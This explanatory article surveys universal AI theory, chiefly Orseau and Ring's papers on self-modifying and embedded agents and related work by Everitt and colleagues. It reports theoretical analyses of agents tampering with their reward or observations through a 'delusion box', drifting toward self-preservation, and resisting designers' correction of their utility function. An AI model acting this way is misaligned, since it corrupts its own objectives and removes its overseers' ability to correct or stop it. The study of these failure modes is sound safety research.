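# Space-Time Embedded Intelligence and Mortal Agents in Universal AI Research

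## What does it mean for a model agent to stand outside its world?

Universal artificial intelligence (universal AI) is the mathematical study of ideal agents that can learn to act well in any environment a computer could in principle simulate. The field began around 2000, when the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an agent he named AIXI. AIXI has unlimited computing power. It considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward.

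AIXI sits outside the environment it acts in. It sends actions in and gets observations back, but its computation happens elsewhere. Most of the theory of learning agents uses the same arrangement. In four papers published in 2011 and 2012, Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring removed this separation in stages. They let the environment read the agent's code, then rewrite the code, then rewrite the agent's memory. In the last paper, the environment itself runs the agent, which they call "space-time embedded". The effect of each change depends on the details of the model they started from.

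### Actions, programs and expected value

Time runs in cycles, and in each cycle the agent outputs an action $a$ and the environment returns an observation $o$. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of a robot, whose action might be a limb movement and whose observation might be a camera image. If the agent learns from reward, each observation also includes a number, the reward. Rewards can be rare. A chess player might get +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at every other moment. The history $h$ is the record of all actions and observations so far.

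The agent does not know what environment it faces. Universal AI models an environment as a computer program $q$ that reads actions and prints observations. A program is consistent with a history if, given the history's actions, it prints exactly the history's observations. Before any interaction, AIXI gives each program the weight $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, so ten extra bits reduce it to about a thousandth. This assignment, called the universal prior, goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Hutter traces it to two much older principles, Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis that fits the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest.

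The prior probability of a history is the total weight of the programs consistent with it:

$$\xi(h) = \sum_{q \text{ consistent with } h} 2^{-|q|}$$

Some programs stop printing, so the total probability can fall as histories grow longer. Mathematicians call an assignment whose total may be less than 1 a semimeasure. Learning needs no separate mechanism, because a program that prints the wrong observation drops out of the sum and the rest keep their weights. Noisy environments need no special treatment either, because each is equivalent to a mixture of deterministic ones.

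To choose an action, the agent looks ahead. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), write the calculation for any prior $\rho$, with AIXI's $\xi$ as a special case:

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\, v_t(hao)$$

$$v_t(h) = w(t,|h|)\,u(h) + \max_{a} v_t(ha)$$

At cycle $t$ the agent takes the action $a$ with the highest $v_t(ha)$. The first line calculates the value of an action by averaging over the observations that might follow it, each weighted by its probability. The second line gives the value of a history once the observation has arrived. The utility function $u$ scores the history, and the horizon function $w$ sets how much that moment counts. The agent then adds the value of the best next action, which it calculates using the first line again. The calculation alternates between averaging over observations, which the agent does not control, and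 maximising over its own actions, until it reaches the horizon.

A small example shows how the agent learns and chooses. The agent faces a machine with two levers, and only two programs could be running it. The shorter program is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 0.6 for the left lever and 0 for the right. The longer program is 5 bits long and gives 0.6 for the left lever and 1 for the right. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/32, so the agent initially assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

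With one cycle left, the left lever is worth 0.6 and the right lever 0.2, so the agent pulls left. It learns nothing from this because both programs predicted 0.6.

With ten cycles left, the agent instead starts with the right lever, even though that pull will probably earn it nothing. The pull reveals which program is running, because a reward of 0 eliminates the long program and a reward of 1 eliminates the short one. In the first case the agent returns to the left lever and collects 0.6 nine times, or 5.4 in all. In the second it stays on the right and collects 10. The value of starting with the right lever is therefore 0.8 × 5.4 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.32, against 6 for pulling left throughout. The two plans tie at six cycles, and with fewer than six left the agent never finds out what the right lever does. The agent needs no added curiosity bonus to explore. It does so when the reward it expects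 to gain later exceeds the reward it expects to lose on the first pull.

AIXI does the same sum over infinitely many programs. No real machine can finish it, though a machine can approach the answer in the limit. Ring and Orseau deliberately accept this because they note that only incomputable agents are guaranteed to find the optimal strategy, and that guarantee is useful for discussing the limits of computable agents. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Hutter and Orseau, explains that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent earns more expected reward on average across all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. In a particular environment, another agent may do better. For instance, if the short program runs the lever machine, a less capable agent that doesn't try the right lever earns 0.6 more than AIXI.

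Programmers have built scaled-down versions of AIXI. One of them, MC-AIXI-CTW, learned tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simple form of poker without being told the rules. But Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that the theory has had little part in driving modern AI. Orseau and Ring's four papers study the ideal agent and contain no experiments.

### Four utility functions

The value calculation does not require utility to be reward. Orseau and Ring compare four agents that differ only in $u$ and $w$.

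| Agent | Utility after cycle $t$ | What the horizon function counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | $r_t$, the latest reward, between 0 and 1 | A fixed number of coming cycles, all equally |
| Goal-seeking | 1 if the agent reaches its goal at cycle $t$, otherwise 0 | Every later cycle, at half the weight of the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | 1 if the agent predicted $o_t$ correctly, otherwise 0 | A fixed number of coming cycles, all equally |
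| Knowledge-seeking | $-\rho(h)$, minus the probability of the history | One cycle only, a fixed distance ahead |

AIXI is the reinforcement-learning agent with $\rho = \xi$. The goal-seeking agent can reach its goal at most once, and the halving weights favor reaching it early. Its goal is a condition on observations alone, so it succeeds if the required observations appear in the history. The prediction-seeking agent always predicts the observation that is most probable under its prior.

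The fourth utility function looks odd at first. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that survive it, so an agent that drives this number down is getting rid of hypotheses as fast as it can. (A negative utility falls outside the range from 0 to 1 that Ring and Orseau prescribe. Adding 1 to it would repair that without changing any choice.)

The four agents behave differently on the lever machine. The reinforcement-learning agent's choice depends on how long it has left. A goal-seeking agent whose goal is to observe a payment of 1 pulls the right lever at once, since no other action can succeed and delay halves the value. The prediction-seeking agent pulls the left lever forever, because both programs agree about that lever and its predictions are sure to be right, whereas its first prediction about the right lever would be wrong one time in five. If the knowledge-seeking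 agent looks one cycle ahead, its utility after a left pull is −5/32 (about −0.156), because both programs remain possible. After a right pull, its utility is −1/8 with probability 0.8 and −1/32 with probability 0.2, which averages about −0.106. This is higher, so the agent pulls the right lever regardless of the payment.

*Self-modification* and its companion papers treat this last agent as a single type, but *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) distinguishes three versions. It calls the one with utility $-\rho(h)$ the "Square" agent. A "Shannon" version uses the negative logarithm of the same probability, and a third, which Orseau introduced in 2014, uses the information gained about which environment is the true one. Strictly speaking, the first two seek improbable observations. In a deterministic environment this amounts to seeking knowledge, but a fair coin keeps producing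 improbable sequences after there is nothing left to learn from it. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accordingly describes these agents as motivated by a desire for surprise. It adds that Orseau's general setting hints at a wide class of utility functions but does not develop it rigorously.

Each of the four agents also has a counterpart that knows the true environment from the start. Its definition replaces $\rho$ with the true environment where the agent averages over observations. Several of Orseau and Ring's arguments concern this informed version. They expect, but do not prove, that the learning agent's behaviour will converge to that of the informed one.

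### The dualistic framework

The equations for all four agents implicitly assume that an environment can affect the agent only through observations and rewards. The programs in the prior only take actions as input and print observations. They cannot read or change the agent's code, and they cannot slow or stop the computation that picks its next action. This holds no matter how hostile the observations and rewards are.

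Because of the $\max$ in the second equation, the agent values a plan as if it will still be there at every later cycle, choosing the action that is best by the same utility function. Suppose the right lever also cut the power to the computer on which the agent runs. The agent could learn that rewards stop after a right pull, if it survived one, but it could not represent the fact that it would no longer be there to pull a lever. In the ten-cycle calculation above, it would still count the nine later pulls.

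The model protects the agent's time and memory in the same way. The environment waits until the agent finishes computing, but AIXI never finishes. Orseau and Ring observe in *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2012) that an actual agent built to this definition would compute forever and never act. The agent also takes $h$ to be the true record of what happened, since nothing could have altered it.

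This is the dualistic framework, which Orseau and Ring call "reminiscent of dualism in the theory of mind", the view that the mind is separate from the physical world. They liken their own final model to physicalism, the view that minds are physical like everything else. They are comparing how the models are structured, not claiming that anyone believes software is immaterial. They grant that the dualistic framework has been quite successful as a working hypothesis, but warn that an agent that does not recognise that something could alter its memory or its computing device "may tend toward highly risky behaviors". *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) repeats a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but does not suppose that the game is simulating him.

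A second obstacle would remain even if AIXI's designers wanted to let it think about itself. Every environment in AIXI's prior is computable, but AIXI itself is not, so no program in the prior describes a world that contains AIXI. Genewein and colleagues still list this among the theory's fundamental problems.

In his 2012 survey, Hutter imagines a humanoid robot with an AIXI brain released into society. He asks whether it would tamper with its own reward, whether it would kill itself, and whether self-preservation can be learned or must be partly innate. He calls many of these questions "essentially unexplored" and cites Orseau and Ring's two 2011 papers for some first formal treatments.

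### A machine that rewrites itself

One earlier design had already given up part of the dualistic picture. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with some ordinary method for dealing with its environment and a second routine that searches for proofs. The proofs start from axioms that describe the hardware, the program's initial code, what its designers know of the environment, and the utility function, which takes the use of computing resources into account. The machine makes a rewrite when it finds a proof that doing so now will yield higher utility than leaving the code as it is. Leaving the code alone includes the option of finding something better later, so a rewrite that passes this test is the best available. Kurt Gödel's self-referential formulas of 1931 inspired the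 design, and its limits are closely related to the ones he found for formal proof, since the machine has to ignore any improvement whose worth it cannot prove. Unlike AIXI, a Gödel machine can change its own code and has to account for the computing resources it uses. But the environment still affects it only through an input variable, which changes only when the machine requests input, so nothing except the machine itself can rewrite its code.

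### Orseau, Ring and the four papers

Orseau took his doctorate in 2007 and was an associate professor at AgroParisTech in Paris when the papers appeared. He later moved to Google DeepMind. Ring was at IDSIA, the institute near Lugano where Schmidhuber also worked. His field, and the subject of his 1994 dissertation, was continual learning, the attempt to build agents that never stop acquiring abilities. Ring describes the joint work on his home page, *Not Actual Size*, as being about "the safety of infinitely powerful AI (and not-quite-so-powerful AI)". The pair won a theory prize named after Solomonoff at the 2011 conference on artificial general intelligence and the Kurzweil award for best idea at the 2012 one. Muehlhauser (2013) mentions both awards in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, an interview for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has its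 own research on agents inside their worlds.

The papers came in two pairs, one for each conference, and each drops one protection that the dualistic framework gives the agent.

*Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) drops the assumption that the agent's code is secret. The environment can read the code but not write it, while the agent can modify itself. The environment can therefore reward the agent for changing its code, and the paper examines which of the four agents would accept such an offer to their own detriment.

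*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, from the same year, no longer protects the agent's code from the environment, which can now write it as well. The paper also adds a device that lets the agent falsify its own observations. An infinitely fast machine outside the world still runs whatever code the environment returns.

The third paper, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), examines what happens when the environment can alter the agent's memory. To study one problem at a time, Orseau and Ring again assume that the environment cannot change the agent's code. An agent whose memory has been altered may remember a history that never happened, and they ask whether it could ever tell.

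*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*, the last of the four, puts both the agent's code and its memory in the environment and removes the outside machine. The agent becomes a string of bits stored in the environment, and the environment determines how much computation it gets.

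## Would an ideal agent rewrite itself into something worse?

In *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents*, Orseau and Ring let an agent modelled on AIXI rewrite its own program. At each step, the agent outputs an ordinary action and the text of the program that will choose its next output. To stay as it is, the agent outputs its current program again. The environment receives both parts of the output, so it can read the program, and an outside machine runs the program.

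This changes the value calculation in one place. A different program may be choosing at later cycles, so the agent can no longer count on taking the best action then and has to work out what that program would do. If $c$ is the program contained in action $a$, the value of the action is

$$v_t(ha) = \sum_{o} \rho(o \mid ha)\,\big[\, w(t,|h'|)\,u(h') + v_t(h'\,c(h')) \,\big], \qquad h' = hao$$

Here $h'$ is the history after the next observation, and $c(h')$ is the action that $c$ would then take. The equation is adapted from Ring and Orseau's companion paper, in which the environment can also change $c$. The agent still picks the action with the highest value, but the equation no longer takes a $\max$ over later actions. If $c$ always pulls the left lever, the agent expects only what the left lever yields. It also evaluates that future with its current utility function, even if $c$ is built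 to pursue something else. Such an agent has no reason to install a worse program unless the environment makes it worthwhile.

### The Simpleton Gambit

Orseau and Ring's test case is an offer they call the Simpleton Gambit. The environment offers the agent a very high reward for turning itself into a simpleton, a program that always takes the same action. That action includes the simpleton's own code, so the change is permanent. According to LessWrong's wiki entry *Simpleton Gambit*, a utility-maximising agent accepts because nothing else it can do would earn as much. If the agent is wrong about the offer, it does very badly.

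Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per cycle by pulling a lever, and the environment offers it 1 per cycle to become a simpleton. If the offer is false, the simpleton gets 0. Let $p$ be the agent's estimate of the probability that the offer is real, and let $n$ be the number of cycles left. The expected reward is $0.6n$ for refusing and $pn$ for accepting, so the agent accepts when $p$ is above 0.6, however many cycles remain.

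A reversible offer with the same payoffs would require far less confidence. If the agent could try the offer for one cycle and then go back to its lever, with ten cycles left it would collect 10 if the promise was true and 5.4 if it was false. Trying would be worthwhile once $p$ exceeded about 0.13. With a hundred cycles left, the threshold would be about 0.015. A long future normally makes experiments easier to justify, but it doesn't help with the original offer because a simpleton cannot go back.

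The agent may also be unable to learn in advance whether the promise will be kept. Suppose only two programs fit its history, one that pays simpletons and one that doesn't. They produce the same observations until the agent accepts, so before then their relative weight under AIXI's prior depends only on their lengths. If the paying program is one bit shorter, it has probability 2/3 and the agent accepts. If the programs are equally long, it has probability 1/2 and the agent refuses. An informed agent, which knows the true environment, would accept only if the promise would be kept.

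Not every type of agent seeks reward, so the environment has to offer each one something that increases its utility. Yampolskiy's *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents* (2014) summarises the 2011 result that, under pressure from the environment, the goal-seeking and knowledge-seeking agents also choose to modify their code. The definitions of their utility functions explain why.

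The environment can tempt a goal-seeking agent to become a simpleton by withholding the observations that satisfy its goal until it does. The agent can reach its goal only once, so it has no use for its abilities afterwards. It is also easier to tempt than the reinforcement-learning agent, because its horizon function halves the value of success with each cycle of delay. If the agent needs four cycles to reach the goal unaided and the environment offers the goal on the next cycle, the agent accepts when $p$ exceeds 1/8.

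A simpleton still receives observations, so an environment that shows surprising things only to simpletons can give a knowledge-seeking agent a reason to become one. Random noise would be enough, since this agent values improbable observations whether or not they teach it anything.

The answer is less clear for the prediction-seeking agent because it depends on where the predictions come from. If the original agent's prior supplies them as part of the scoring, the environment can give simpletons a constant, perfectly predictable stream of observations. If the program in charge has to make the predictions itself, a simpleton can only make one prediction, and the environment would have to make that prediction come true.

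Yampolskiy's summary also covers the survival agent, whose only goal is to keep its original code intact. It definitely refuses the rewrite, since its utility would be 0 at every cycle afterward, whatever reward it was offered.

Ring and Orseau trace their notion of mortality to this model. They call an agent mortal if it can change its code so that it no longer optimises its utility function. The environment cannot kill the agent directly and can only give it a reason to make this change. The outside machine keeps running the simpleton after this kind of death, and if the promise was true, the maximum reward keeps arriving. The agent may do better by its original utility function than if it had stayed alive, but it can no longer respond to anything, including an end to the rewards.

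### When self-modification is harmless

In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals. A goal is more likely to be achieved if the system's future versions also pursue it, so the system has a reason not to change it. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues proved a formal version of this argument and showed that the argument fails for some kinds of agent.

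They use two models of self-modification. In the policy model, each action names the policy that will choose the next action, much as in Orseau and Ring's paper. The agent chooses among names, which can be computer programs, because it cannot have a separate action for every possible policy. A policy assigns an action to every history, so there are more policies than actions. In the utility model, each action selects the agent's next utility function, which the agent then acts to maximise. Ordinary learning is not self-modification in either model, because an agent that improves with experience still follows one fixed rule from histories to actions.

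Everitt and colleagues' main example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function is the reward it receives for legal moves and wins. The agent discovers a bug that lets it submit a command in place of a move, and the command resets its utility function to one that returns 1 whatever happens. Whether it uses the command depends on how it evaluates the future, and the paper distinguishes three ways of doing so:

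$$Q^{\text{hedonistic}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_{t+1} + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]$$

$$Q^{\text{ignorant}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi}\,]$$

$$Q^{\text{realistic}} = \mathbb{E}\,[\,u_t + \gamma V^{\pi_{t+1}}\,]$$

In each line, $Q$ is the value of an action, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over what the agent might observe next. $V$ is the value of everything after that, calculated by the same rule, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts each further step. The agent's present utility function and policy are $u_t$ and $\pi$, and the ones it is about to adopt are $u_{t+1}$ and $\pi_{t+1}$. A hedonistic agent evaluates the future with its new utility function. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but assumes that its present policy will keep choosing its actions. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts that the new policy will choose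 its actions.

In the chess example, suppose the agent earns an average of 0.6 per move when it tries to win and 0.1 when it doesn't care how it plays. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, so a steady 1 per move is worth 10 in total, and the agent can make one last good move along with the rewrite. Leaving its utility function alone is then worth 6 to all three agents.

| Agent | Value it assigns to the rewrite | What it does |
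|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 10, because the new function returns 1 at every move | Rewrites itself |
| Ignorant | 6, because it expects to go on playing well | Has no preference, so may do either |
| Realistic | 1.5, from one good move followed by careless ones | Leaves its utility function alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove that, whatever these numbers are, any hedonistic agent does best by switching to a utility function that always returns 1, since no plan can be worth more. They consider the hedonistic agent the most dangerous of the three designs, because after the switch it may care only about surviving to enjoy its new utility, which could make it hard to stop. In a milder case, it would not mind being shut down. Yampolskiy describes something similar in Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat built in the late 1970s that could change its own goals. One night it changed its rules to value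 "making no errors at all" as highly as making discoveries, and then did nothing until morning.

The ignorant agent doesn't want to change, but it may damage itself by accident because it doesn't know that a rewrite would affect how it acts. Everitt and colleagues note that agents built on the dualistic framework are typically ignorant in this sense.

They prove that self-modification is harmless for the realistic agent if its initial policy is optimal, in the sense that every policy it later installs chooses actions that are just as good by the initial utility function. Suppose the agent's current policy is optimal, and a possible successor would choose badly after some possible observation. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so this successor has a strictly lower expected utility than the original policy, which the agent could also choose. An agent following an optimal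 policy therefore doesn't install that successor, and the same reasoning applies to whatever successor it does install.

The theorem still allows useful rewrites, such as one that makes the same choices with less computation. A successor may even contain terrible instructions, as long as they apply only to situations that the agent's own choices keep it from reaching. Bill Hibbard showed in 2012 that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. But ignorant agents also have such a policy, and they may still wreck themselves when two options look equally good. The new theorem covers every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however it breaks ties.

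Everitt and colleagues regard Orseau and Ring's 2011 value function as equivalent to the realistic one. Orseau and Ring's agents still accept the Simpleton Gambit because it violates an assumption of the theorem, that the agent's observations depend on what it does in the world and never on which policy or utility function it installs. In the gambit, the environment reads the installed program and rewards the agent for it. If the chess server gave a reward of 1 per move to any player that turned itself into a simpleton, a realistic agent would value the rewrite at 10 and accept.

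Everitt and colleagues call this assumption mainly technical, and reasonable if the agent's internals have some integrity. It suits a program that nobody else can inspect, but is much harder to defend for an agent inside its world, where people or other programs may read its code and want to change it for their own reasons. Orseau told Muehlhauser that he expects advanced systems to face "a gigantic number of cracking and modification attempts".

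The two papers also differ over what counts as harm. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its expected utility under the initial utility function. By that measure, an agent that accepts an honest gambit has done well, even though it can never make another decision. Their theorem rules out rewrites that lose utility, but it still allows an agent to give up its abilities in exchange for enough utility.

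Goal preservation also has drawbacks. If the designers specify the initial utility function wrongly, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent designed to revise its utility function as it learns may want to modify itself to stop learning. It may also remove any exploration that its designers added if exploring lowers its expected utility. The theorem also does not rule out the chess player tampering with the chess program so that it reports wins that never happened, since this changes the agent's observations but not its utility function.

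### Agents that are slightly less than perfect

Everitt and colleagues allow the agent to make any modification at any time. This exaggerates its abilities but makes the theorem stronger, because an agent with fewer options has fewer ways to harm itself. Other assumptions are harder to meet. The agent has to know in advance what each modification will do, which Everitt and colleagues name as the next assumption to relax. It also has to find the exact optimum over an endless future. Its beliefs need not follow the universal prior, but in general it needs unlimited computation, as AIXI does.

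In 2016, Everitt and colleagues thought that agents able to discover unexpected ways of modifying themselves might still be some time off. Some programs are now designed to edit their own code. *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025) describes one that works on its entire Python codebase. Such systems tend to favour a rewrite if the new version scores higher on a benchmark, which is far from exact optimisation.

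Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that even a small departure from exact optimisation can undo the guarantee. They consider an agent whose choices may fall short of the best available value by up to a small amount $\varepsilon$. If it cannot modify itself, its shortfall stays within $\varepsilon$ at every step. If it can, the expected shortfall at step $t$ can grow to

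$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{\,t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

This happens because the agent discounts the future. A loss of $\delta$ at step $t$ counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$ at the start, so an agent that tolerates an error of $\varepsilon$ now may install a successor that will lose far more value later. With $\gamma$ at 0.9 and $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the initial tolerance is 1% of the maximum value of 10, but the possible loss reaches about 1 by step 23 and the full 10 by step 45. Heavier discounting makes the possible loss grow faster.

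Mistaken knowledge is less dangerous. Tětek and colleagues also study agents that optimise perfectly but have slightly wrong beliefs, a slightly wrong utility function or the wrong discount factor. These agents lose some value, but self-modification doesn't increase the loss, because they never install a successor that looks worse by their own nearly correct standards. For example, if the utility function is off by at most 0.01 per step and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the loss is at most 0.2, whether or not the agent can modify itself.

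These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that every imperfect agent would decline this badly. How much the result matters also depends on why the agent discounts. If its designers care that much less about later steps, they lose at most $\varepsilon$ by their own measure. If they care about the long run and added the discount only to make planning manageable, the agent can go badly wrong later even though it met its specification at the start.

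Tětek and colleagues keep the assumption that observations do not depend on modifications, so their analysis leaves out the Simpleton Gambit as well. They also keep the dualistic framework and represent self-modification as a special kind of action. They doubt that self-modification could be defined for an agent that is fully part of its environment, since no clear boundary would separate changing itself from changing the world.

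## What does an agent pursue once it can fake its inputs and be destroyed?

A robot that earns reward for moving forward without hitting anything soon learns to drive in circles. Ring and Orseau use this example in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* to show how easily a utility function can reward behavior its designer didn't intend. A more capable agent could ignore the task altogether by reprogramming the hardware that measures its reward. Ring and Orseau first work out which of their four agents would do this if nothing could harm them. They then let the environment overwrite the agents' code, so the agents can be destroyed.

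### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau divide the world into an inner environment, where everything of interest to the designers happens, and a delusion box, which sits between the inner environment and the agent. Each action has two parts, a program $d$ for the box and an ordinary action $a^e$ for the inner environment. The inner environment responds to $a^e$ with an observation $o^e$. The box then runs $d$ on that observation, and the agent receives only the result:

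$$o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$$

At the start, $d$ passes every observation through unchanged. The inner environment cannot read $d$, so it cannot punish the agent for using the box. The agent does not know in advance that its actions have two parts. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to assign some probability $P$ to the existence of a box, and that $P$ can become as high as their arguments require.

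The reinforcement-learning agent can send the box a program that replaces its reward with 1, the maximum, and leaves the rest of the observation alone. If the box exists, this earns 1 per cycle, so the plan is worth at least $P$ per cycle. Let $r$ be the average reward the agent would earn without using the box in a world that has one. For a world that has no box, Ring and Orseau generously assume that the agent would earn the maximum by leaving the box program alone. Doing so is then worth at most $Pr + (1-P)$, and the agent uses the box once

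$$P > Pr + (1-P), \quad\text{that is,}\quad P > \frac{1}{2-r}$$

| Average reward without the box, $r$ | The agent uses the box once $P$ exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.91 |

An agent that is already doing well needs stronger evidence that the box exists. But the threshold stays below 1 for any $r$ below 1, so enough evidence will always persuade it. These figures are upper limits, because the calculation assumes the agent gets no reward when it tries to use a box that isn't there. If the agent loses no reward by running a useless program, it should try the box at any $P$ above 0.

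As with the Simpleton Gambit, the goal-seeking agent is usually easier to tempt, because each cycle of delay halves the value of success. If it could satisfy its goal with $k$ faked observations but would need $l$ cycles to reach it without faking, it uses the box once $P$ exceeds $2^{k-l}$. For example, if $k$ is 2 and $l$ is 10, any $P$ above 1/256 is enough.

For the prediction-seeking agent, the argument depends on how many mistakes it makes while learning. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight in its prior, so it makes roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before it can predict a world $q$ reliably. Suppose all the worlds with a delusion box together have a prior weight of $2^{-20}$, and the true world alone has $2^{-1000}$. The agent would make about 20 mistakes before learning that a box exists and about 1,000 before learning how the world behaves. Once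 it thinks a box is more likely than not, it programs the box to output something predictable, such as endless zeros, so it never has to learn the rest of the world's behavior.

The knowledge-seeking agent gains nothing from that row of zeros. Suppose both candidate programs for the lever machine include a delusion box. If the agent fakes its next observation, both programs predict the fake correctly and neither is ruled out, so the agent's utility is −5/32, the same as after an uninformative pull of the left lever. Pulling the right lever and looking at the result is still worth more, at about −0.106. In general, the agent would see the same fakes in every world that has a box, so it has to look at the inner environment to learn more about which of those worlds it is in.

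Ring and Orseau make this argument for the informed version of the agent, and they conclude only that it "will not consistently use" the box, so it could still try the box occasionally. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Orseau explained more simply that the agent cannot put new knowledge into the world because it already knows what it would put there. He thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial utility function with this property.

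The other three agents differ in how much they lose touch with the world. The reinforcement-learning agent falsifies one number and can still see everything else. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents have to overwrite the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau consider this closer to human drug use, since the reinforcement-learning agent can still reason and take in information.

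According to the LessWrong wiki entry *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel. This behaviour is called wireheading, after experiments in the 1950s in which rats neglected food to press a bar that stimulated the reward centres of their brains. The delusion box extends the idea to agents that have no reward signal. Ring and Orseau note that a Gödel machine would not be immune either.

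### An agent with something to lose

So far, the agents can use the box forever without risk. In the second half of the paper, Ring and Orseau put the agent's code in the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An action now has three parts: a program for the box, an action for the inner environment, and the code the agent proposes to run next. The environment returns an observation and the code that will actually run, which may differ from the code the agent proposed. The outside machine still runs this code.

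For comparison, Ring and Orseau give the survival agent a formal definition, with $c_0$ as its original code:

$$u_t = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c_t = c_0 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Like the reinforcement-learning agent, the survival agent gives equal weight to each of a fixed number of future cycles. It has some reason to learn about its environment, since it can avoid only the dangers it can predict. But Ring and Orseau describe an environment in which it stops exploring. Action 1 is safe there, while action 0 deletes the agent's code for one cycle and then restores it. The agent loses one unit of utility with each deletion, and action 1 already provides the maximum. Once the agent is confident enough that its environment works this way, it never chooses action 0 again, so it would not find out if action 0 later became the only escape from a new threat.

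A reinforcement-learning agent with a delusion box can end up with the same priorities. Suppose it has 100 cycles left and can choose between two levers. The safe lever gives a reward of 0.6 per cycle. The risky lever gives 0.9 but has a 10% chance of destroying the agent's code at the start. Without a delusion box, the agent chooses the risky lever because its expected total reward is 81, compared with 60 for the safe one. With the box, the agent can set its reward to 1 per cycle whichever lever it pulls, so it chooses the safe lever, which now has an expected total of 100, compared with 90 for the risky one. Its reward per cycle is already at the maximum, so the agent can increase its expected total only by improving its chances of survival.

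Ring and Orseau argue that the two agents are exactly equivalent under two special conditions. First, the agent's code can only ever be the original program or a simpleton that makes the box output 0. Second, the original agent can set its reward to 1 and still receive true information, including its true reward, in the rest of its observation. The intact agent then always receives 1 and the simpleton always receives 0, so utility is 1 exactly when the code is intact. The survival agent scores itself the same way, apart from a one-cycle difference in when the code counts. The horizon functions are also the same, so both agents choose the same actions.

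The equivalence depends on both conditions. If using the box hid the inner environment, the agent would have to choose between a perfect reward and watching for danger. The limit to two programs matters even more. A third program could always set the reward to 1 and copy itself forward. In a safe world, the reinforcement-learning agent would value turning into this program as highly as staying intact, because any program that keeps its reward at 1 will do. The survival agent would count the change as a total loss. The equivalence is therefore most convincing in dangerous environments, where only a capable program could keep the reward coming. The argument also covers only informed agents.

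*Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* cites Ring and Orseau on wireheading but suggests that a reward-seeking agent may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect its own hardware. This reasoning applies to AIXI, whose equations leave out its own computation, but not to the agent in the second half of Ring and Orseau's paper, which takes into account what will happen to its code and has a strong reason to protect it.

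The goal-seeking agent faces a harder choice, because using the box means faking the observations it needs to spot threats. Ring and Orseau see two likely outcomes. The agent may first find a safe state, "by hiding, by eliminating threats, or by negotiating with the environment", and then use the box for as long as it needs to. Or it may pursue its goal without the box, unless that looks more dangerous than using it.

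The prediction-seeking agent has a similar problem. In Ring and Orseau's special case, the simpleton leaves the box open and faces a complex world that it predicts badly. The original agent therefore has an incentive to stay intact, like the survival agent. But it has to observe the world to learn about dangers, and this leads to prediction errors. Ring and Orseau expect that it may still find the box "quite appealing".

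The knowledge-seeking agent also has to stay intact to keep choosing informative actions, and Ring and Orseau expect the threat of death to make it more timid. They argue that it still doesn't become a mere survival agent. They simplify the argument by using a related agent that scores 1 whenever an observation differs from its prediction, and they assume that after a modification it would see only a predictable 0. Staying intact is then necessary for surprise but not sufficient, so the agent has to keep looking for things it cannot predict. The assumption rules out an environment where only simpletons get surprising observations, which is how the Simpleton Gambit would tempt this agent.

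Ring and Orseau call most of their results "statements" and "arguments", explaining that these are less rigorous than theorems and proofs. Of the seven numbered statements, the one about the reinforcement-learning agent and the delusion box follows almost directly from the algebra above. The claim that real reward-seeking agents would become survival agents depends on how far results from a world with only two possible programs generalise.

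### Noise that looks like knowledge

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for artificial general intelligence, since it is the only one of the four agents that doesn't deceive itself. Orseau later told Muehlhauser that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic environments. It can mistake noise for information and "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", which he thought could well be called self-delusion.

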